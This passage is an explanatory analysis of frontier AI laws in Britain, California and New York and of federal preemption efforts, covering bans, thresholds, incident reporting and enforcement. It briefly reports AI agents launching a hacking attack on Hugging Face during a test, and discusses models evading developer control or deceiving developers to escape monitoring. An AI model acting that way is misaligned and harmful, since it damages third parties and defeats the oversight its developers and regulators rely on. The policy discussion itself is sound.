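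The rule on AI research would still let developers use AI to write code and run experiments if a person approved the goals and methods before each important stage. Developers could not let a system direct the research itself. The rule would therefore prohibit the process many researchers fear most, in which AI builds more capable AI with little human involvement.

A company that broke the central ban could pay a penalty of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, compared with 3 percent under the AI Act. A court would also have to order the model destroyed, unless investigators needed it as evidence. The home secretary could suspend work that risked contributing to superintelligence and issue emergency directions, lasting up to six months at a time, even to a company that had broken no rule. Inspectors could test a model without letting the company watch.

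The draft makes ignoring the required precautions an offence, but the clause that sets the fine refers to the wrong subsection. It also covers only activities that take place at least partly in Britain. A company that designed a model in London and trained it in Texas would probably be covered, but one that did everything in Texas would not, even if its system threatened Britain just as much. To close this gap, the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting at least every six months.

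### Two committees call for legislation

Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for an AI bill on 14 September 2026, six days after he proposed the ban. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy, with examples such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. The committee wants a single regulator, bans on some uses and prior approval, in effect licensing, for certain high-risk systems.

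The committee's reasons for wanting an AI bill have little to do with extinction, but some of its criticisms also apply to that risk. According to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British law mostly places responsibility on those who use AI, not those who design it, and regulators cannot prevent the release of a dangerous system. Companies deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. The government missed its mid-November deadline to reply to the committee.

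A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, dealt with frontier AI directly. It opened an inquiry in October with testimony from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in British rules, including no definition of acceptable risk, no mandatory incident reporting, no controls on models that companies use internally, and no power to halt deployment.

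The risk thresholds proposed by Koessler and colleagues were meant to fill the first of these gaps. The committee argues that government, answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Its recommendations include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Unlike Sobel's bill, this duty would not require Parliament to define superintelligence or ban research towards it.

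The government did not rule out such measures. In September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government wanted to lead internationally but could not agree on how far its own rules should go or which risks they should address.

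### Burnham's statement and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs, that humans must always keep control of AI. The day before, he had received a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it if development continued as it was, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). They also found that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof the methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

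Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. His official statement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), did not use the word extinction or give a probability. Sunak had quoted a warning of a more extreme outcome but called that outcome remote, whereas Burnham said a less extreme one might be close. Burnham's message gives a government more reason to act soon.

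Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and intervene;
- developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

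Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that the institute would publish proposed international standards. At home, the government asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The bill it promised to pass concerns cybersecurity, not loss of control, and would set stricter rules for essential services and data centres. International agreement will come before a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

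### Should Britain wait for an international agreement?

The strongest argument for Burnham's order is that companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. In September, the government rejected a legal kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still develop or use it, according to a BBC article reposted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This argument is especially strong for extinction, because a border offers no protection from it. If a tenth of the work that might lead to superintelligence took place in Britain, and half of that work moved abroad after a ban, the ban would remove at most a twentieth of the risk.

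Britain also has something to lose by legislating. The institute depends on companies' goodwill for early access to their models, and a harsh law might make them less cooperative. A law written now might also conflict with whatever the G20 agrees. Britain has brought rivals together before, when both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

However, Bletchley is also evidence against relying on diplomacy. Three years and several summits later, it has led to no binding international limit on frontier AI. Britain itself joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the February 2025 Paris summit, which Britain said lacked clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. G20 leaders work by consensus and their declarations do not bind companies, so even a successful Manchester Compact would need national laws to make developers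 obey it.

ControlAI proposes that Britain pursue a domestic ban and a treaty at the same time, with the ban as a first step towards the treaty. Other governments may take Britain more seriously if it accepts the restrictions it asks of them. But Britain has a smaller AI industry than the United States or China and would give up less, so its example may not persuade them.

The argument for waiting is convincing for a ban but much weaker for milder duties. A developer can evade a ban by moving its research team abroad, but incident reports are useful whether or not other countries require them. Parliament could give the institute a right to test models before their British release, and require developers to report serious failures, without settling whether anyone may build superintelligence. A company might withhold a model from Britain in response, but it would lose British customers to avoid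 a fairly cheap obligation. These duties would also put two of Burnham's four principles into British law before he asks other governments to adopt them.

Waiting would also delay legislation. If G20 leaders agree the compact late in 2027 and ministers only then introduce a bill, it could hardly take effect before the second half of 2028. The next general election is due by August 2029, so a delay like the one to Labour's first AI bill could leave the decision to another government.

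## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier models, both written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage such risks, but lets them decide whether to release a model.

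### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of that compute, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the bill covered models that did not exist yet.

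Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the cost threshold would have risen only with inflation unless the legislature amended it. At the chip prices assumed earlier for the EU threshold, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If those prices halved, the same training run would cost $70 million and the bill would not have covered the model, however dangerous it was.

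The bill listed four kinds of "critical harm":

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same would be guilty of a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
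- other harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties". Under the bill, a model's escape from its developer's control would have counted as a critical harm only if the model also did enormous damage.

Before training began, a developer had to be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety protocol that explained when it would do so, and publish a version without trade secrets. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines that customer rented. Neither shutdown capability would have been much use against a model that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

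SB 1047's strictest clause would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban would have covered private use inside a company, where the EU's AI Act may not apply. For example, a company could not have secretly used such a model to design its successor.

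SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care on developers rather than making them automatically liable for a catastrophe. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. For most violations, only the state attorney general could have sued. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order to stop a violation.

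### How the expert warnings entered the debate

One of SB 1047's official sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted that statement in its analysis of the bill, along with a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The analysis also quoted Hinton, who wanted "legislation with real teeth", and Bengio, who called the bill a practical approach to testing powerful systems.

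The Assembly committee began its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee concluded that the amended bill was a strong framework for dealing with that danger.

Neither analysis cited Grace's survey, published in January 2024, or any other probability of extinction. Wiener's statement to both committees discussed medicine, wildfire forecasting and the harm earlier technologies had done when their growth was uncontrolled, but did not mention extinction. The bill's findings mentioned weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The extinction warning therefore appeared in the official record but not in the legal text. That still has some value, because California courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear.

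In August, Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) described SB 1047 as the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it included no licensing. The professors gave no figure for the danger, but wrote that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety tests and precautions. They added that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. Companies would still have had a reason to object, since they would have had to pay for audits, tests and lawyers even if no catastrophe was possible. But those expenses would have been small compared with the cost of training, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million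 to train.

### The amendments

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the industry's opposition, called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that does not exist. The Senate committee replied that developers who could not rule out such capabilities could still train the model with extra safeguards. The Assembly committee nevertheless removed the pre-training decision in June, so that developers had the same duties for every covered model.

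The March version also barred developers from beginning training if an unreasonable risk remained, while the final bill restricted only what they did with the finished model. Dropping the training restriction may have been the most important concession for loss of control, since the danger can begin before training ends.

Other changes reduced the power of the state. Wiener had planned a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but the final bill had only a nine-member board and an existing agency that would write some of the rules. The bill no longer required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Developers had to take "reasonable care" against critical harms, whereas earlier versions had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. One amendment made the bill stricter by moving the start of required outside audits from 2028, the date in the June version,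 to 2026.

### The opponents

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the current boom in AI, criticised SB 1047 in Fortune in August 2024. She argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from publishing models that universities and start-ups depend on. She also objected that it did nothing about existing harms such as bias and deepfakes.

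Her point about shutdown was largely out of date. The June amendments had limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, so a university could have downloaded a model that had no kill switch. Her point about misuse was stronger, because developers still had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause critical harm, and a company that publishes a model cannot supervise everyone who modifies it. The scope of this duty is uncertain. Read literally, the final definition included fine-tuned copies (those trained further on new data) only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This was probably a drafting mistake, since removing a model's safeguards can cost far less.

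Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. An electric motor can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, he wrote, and it makes more sense to regulate bombs than motors. The analogy works for misuse, where a person chooses the purpose. It is much less convincing for a system that acts on its own, because the danger then comes from the model itself and there may be no harmful application to regulate.

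The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about machines out of control. The Senate committee responded by citing the 2023 statement and the scientists who had signed it. Their warning showed that serious people believed in the danger.

Some of Wiener's fellow Democrats in the US Congress also objected to SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected misinformation, discrimination and other present harms. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged improvements but wrote that the bill's basic design "still" had "substantial problems".

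The Nation (2024) accused the industry of hypocrisy for warning of extinction and then fighting the bill. The charge fits some companies better than others. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the 2023 statement. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should make such rules, while Anthropic wrote after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Meta also opposed the bill, but its leaders had not signed the statement.

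### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. In a passage quoted by The Hill, he wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of whether people used a system in high-risk settings, and that it imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

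These objections conflict. The bill covered too little if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, but too much if the basic functions of a large model need no special rules. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener said that Newsom thought the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The argument about high-risk settings makes sense for recruitment or medical software, but not for loss of control, which depends on what a model can do and could begin in an office that uses the model only to write code.

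SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, also selects models by compute, regardless of the setting in which people use them. His reasons for the veto therefore do not explain why he accepted SB 53; he probably did so because its duties are milder.

### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

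Newsom had asked for policy based on evidence. The working group counted simulations, theoretical models and adversarial tests as evidence, rejecting the view, common among opponents of regulation, that only harm that has already happened counts. It noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. It also cited the history of tobacco, in which manufacturers knew far more about the danger than the public did and governments acted decades late.

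The comparison with nuclear weapons supports acting before a biological or cyber disaster, because developers can measure how much a model helps with each step toward causing one. It gives weaker support for acting on extinction risk, because no theory predicts what a superintelligence would do. Without giving a probability, the working group wrote that it was unsure whether the people who warned of the most extreme risks were right, but that the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious if they were.

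Its near-term priorities were transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. These measures give the government information that it could later use to justify stricter rules, but none of them prevents a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In July he rewrote it to follow the working group's report, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. The resulting law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

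- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 is more explicit about loss of control than SB 1047 was. It includes loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk and lists it in its findings as a danger of advanced AI, alongside hacking and biological attacks. Neither the definition nor the findings mention extinction.

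| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| If a model is too dangerous | No release and no ordinary internal use | The developer follows its own safety framework |
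| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The revenue trigger protects small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. If such a company passed 10^26 FLOP, it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about any model it released, but it would not have to publish a safety framework and could not be fined under the law.

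A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it uses, and how it protects its models from theft. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that one evades oversight. The company regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use. These summaries give California some information about unreleased models, but the state cannot forbid a company to use them.

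Under SB 53, the company must follow the framework it publishes and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, much as the EU's Code of Practice does. But the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Under SB 53, employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities without retaliation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. SB 1047 would have protected any employee of a covered developer, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. An engineer who sees something alarming but doesn't work on the most serious risks may therefore have less protection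 under SB 53.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes, and the AI Act could fine it up to $600 million. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably stronger incentives to comply.

### Fifty deaths and 410 million

The median answer to the basic question in Grace's survey was 5 percent. If all of that were extinction, the expected number of deaths among 8.2 billion people would be

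0.05 × 8.2 billion = 410 million

The expected toll of 410 million deaths is about eight million times 51, the smallest death toll that counts as catastrophic under SB 53. But the 410 million is a probability multiplied by a loss, whereas the 51 is the size of a single event. If an accident that killed 51 people also had a 5 percent chance of happening, its expected toll would be between two and three deaths. A 1 in 160 million chance of extinction has the same expected toll as an accident that is certain to kill 51 people.

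The threshold of more than 50 deaths is a minimum, so it also covers the risk of human extinction. Raising it to a billion deaths would add no protection against extinction, and would let a developer ignore the risk of a biological attack that might kill a million people.

A low death threshold is also easier to enforce. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice produce a pathogen, and a court can examine an incident in which 60 people died. Many precautions, such as secure storage and reliable oversight, help to prevent both local and global disasters. A legislator who thinks extinction is impossible can still vote for a law against smaller disasters. The original version of SB 53 passed the state Senate 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

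The limit of $1 billion is of a similar size. At $10 million per statistical life, the value used earlier, it equals 100 deaths.

A drawback of SB 53 is that, like the AI Act, it does not tell companies to prioritize the worst outcomes. A company could concentrate on accidents with 60 victims, neglect a less likely route to extinction, and still comply if its framework looked reasonable. The maximum fine would be the same for either risk. The low threshold of 50 deaths gives the state time to react if failures of control begin small, but there may be no accident of that size to learn from if the first serious failure involves a system that nobody can stop.

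### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. Anthropic had published its framework for complying with the law a few days earlier. In February, Fortune reported the first public accusation of a violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released a coding model with advanced hacking abilities without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

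SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, though the attack resembled, on a small scale, the kind of event safety researchers fear. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents injured nobody and began their attack during a test of their hacking abilities, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model did something other than what a user requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

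Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. He was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also accuses it of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026) and obstructing state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer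 hacking spree*, 2026).

Public nuisance law is far older than any AI law, and California has used it against the makers of lead paint. It lets a court order a company to remove a danger, which may be more useful to the state than a fine of $1 million. If the claim succeeds, California will have a power over unsafe testing under general law that SB 53 does not provide. But a lawsuit takes years and usually follows an incident, so it is a poor substitute for rules that apply beforehand.

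Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would be difficult. The group argued that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions because it does not audit developers. As of early December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported.

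## New York's RAISE Act and the attempts to override state laws

In June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Its central rule, like SB 1047's, would have barred the largest developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to drop that rule and adopt most of the text of California's SB 53. Meanwhile, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI.

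### What the bill first required

Alex Bores, a Democratic Assemblymember from Manhattan and former computer engineer, introduced the bill in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn sponsored it in the state Senate. The version that both chambers passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

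Like the ban in SB 1047, this one covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release to customers. The company would have judged the risk itself, without needing a license, and the attorney general could have sued if that judgment was wrong. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores described the ban as covering models that a company's own tests found too dangerous. The bill's text was stricter, since a company that tested carelessly and found nothing could still have violated the ban. But the bill set no numerical threshold for judges to use in deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

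The table compares the March version, published by the New York State Senate, with the June version and the final text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as a separate bill.

| | March 2025 | June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trigger | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Same | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
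| Outside audit | Every year | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 5 percent of compute costs, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | Same | 1 January 2027 |

The legislature removed the audits and whistleblower protection from the bill before it reached Hochul. It also changed the penalties in a way that helped the biggest companies. For a developer that had spent $2 billion on training, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million, and Hochul's amendments then cut it to $1 million.

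### What survived the governor's changes

Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed replacing it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors at first refused, then negotiated some stricter provisions back in. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

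The final law differs from California's mainly in four ways:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, counting from when they have good reason to believe it happened.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, supervises the law. Developers pay for the office, and it can write rules.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, whereas California's stays at $1 million.
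- The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that New York's law, unlike California's, does not protect whistleblowers but does require large developers to file a statement of who owns them. A company may not operate a frontier model in the state without this statement. The requirement differs from licensing because the law gives the office no power to refuse a properly completed statement. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

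New York also copied California's narrow definition of an incident, which limits the effect of the shorter reporting deadline. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may not meet that definition. The June version of the bill had a broader definition, similar to SB 1047's, with no exception for tests. Under that version, which would have been in force by late March 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. The new office may be able to close this gap, since the law lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

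Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". New York's law does go further than California's on deadlines and supervision, but New York ended up with the same rules as California on whether a company may release a dangerous model.

### How the sponsors used expert warnings

In their 2025 article *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, Bores and Gounardes wrote that AI in the wrong hands "poses existential risks to humanity". They gave no probability of extinction, and their examples were cyberattacks, biological weapons and severe financial harm, most of which humanity would survive. They quoted the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and Anthropic's warning that federal legislation might come too late. They also cited a finding from the International AI Safety Report that, 72 percent of the time, experts had preferred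 one model's plans for biological weapons to plans by people with doctorates.

The sponsors' announcement of the signing, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), quoted the same report on "society losing control over general-purpose AI". But Bores's main argument was about competition. He wrote that if one company tests a model for six months and a rival launches first after testing for three, the first company will cut its testing to three months next time, then two, then one. A legal minimum would stop this. This argument does not depend on believing in extinction risk, which probably helped the bill win votes from most Republicans as well as nearly every Democrat.

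Very little of this reached the legal text. The June version had no findings at all. The final law has ten, and only one expresses the experts' fear, saying "there is concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes loss of control, but its findings do not name loss of control as a danger, as California's do. Neither version of the RAISE Act mentions extinction.

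### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed to bar states from regulating AI models for ten years. They put the moratorium in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In a joint statement, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (Gounardes, 2025), Gounardes and Bores called it a "10-year regulatory vacuum" because it would not have replaced state laws with a federal safety rule. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. If it had passed, states could not have regulated AI models until 2035, near the end of the decade that Hubinger's extinction estimate covers.

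President Trump then tried to achieve part of this without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025) says the order was designed to block the type of law that Hochul signed eight days later. But a president cannot repeal a state law, so the RAISE Act remains valid unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

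On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" and says states should not regulate AI development. It would let states keep general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection, control where companies build data centres, and decide how their own agencies use AI.

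The framework does not mention extinction, loss of control or catastrophic risk. Its closest recommendation is that Congress ensure national security agencies can understand what frontier models can do. It also recommends against creating any new federal body to write rules for AI. If Congress followed the framework, it would probably override the RAISE Act and SB 53 without passing a federal equivalent. California's public nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI might survive, because it relies on a general law.

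### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

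Unlike the moratorium, the draft replaced the duties it removed with new ones. It used SB 53's thresholds for revenue, casualties and damage. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire an outside organisation, licensed through CAISI, to check twice a year whether they complied and whether their frameworks were adequate. The draft also protected whistleblowers, including contractors. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, as much as the highest penalty in New York's June 2025 bill.

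The draft would be stricter than New York's law in most respects, since it would restore the audits and whistleblower protection that Bores had lost. Its main weakness by comparison would be slower incident reporting, because developers would again have 15 days to report. Like the state laws, the draft does not appear to ban the release of a dangerous model.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it too weak to justify overriding the states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the current minimum standard into a maximum. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the effort in general but objected to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime". Under the draft, CAISI's powers would end three years after enactment, about when the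 states regained their power to legislate, so the outside checks could lapse just as the states had to start writing laws again.

### One national rule or state laws

The White House argues that AI development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. This argument is especially strong when applied to extinction risk, because only the federal government can negotiate with China, use classified intelligence to test a model, or control chip exports. A state law also affects people who had no vote on it, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for New York.

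The industry more often complains about cost. In its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), NetChoice warned Hochul of a "harmful patchwork" of state rules for a national issue. So far the rules differ little, since California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both states' deadlines. Tech:NYC, a local industry group, welcomed the alignment for this reason in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside safety audits. The complaint will become more serious if other states follow and each designs its own audit.

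Bores agrees that Congress should set federal standards, but wrote that "until they do, states must act". He pointed out that New York had imposed cybersecurity rules on financial companies in 2017 and Wall Street had not moved to Delaware. This is reassuring about the economic cost of such rules, but it is weaker evidence of their benefits, because data breaches happen often enough for regulators to learn from them and AI catastrophes may not. State laws are also useful when experts understand a danger poorly, because legislatures can try different rules and Congress can copy the ones that work. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, for example, borrowed its definitions from California.

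A federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further is compatible with the best arguments on both sides. Preemption is also defensible if the federal duties are at least as strict as the state duties they replace. The moratorium and the White House framework do not meet that condition, while the Obernolte–Trahan draft comes close.

### The campaign against Bores

In November 2025, when Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a super PAC, chose him as its first target, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, NOTUS reports in *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked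 Successor Wins New York Primary*.

Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against Bores, while groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million to support him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another Assemblymember, with 35.0 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39.1 percent.

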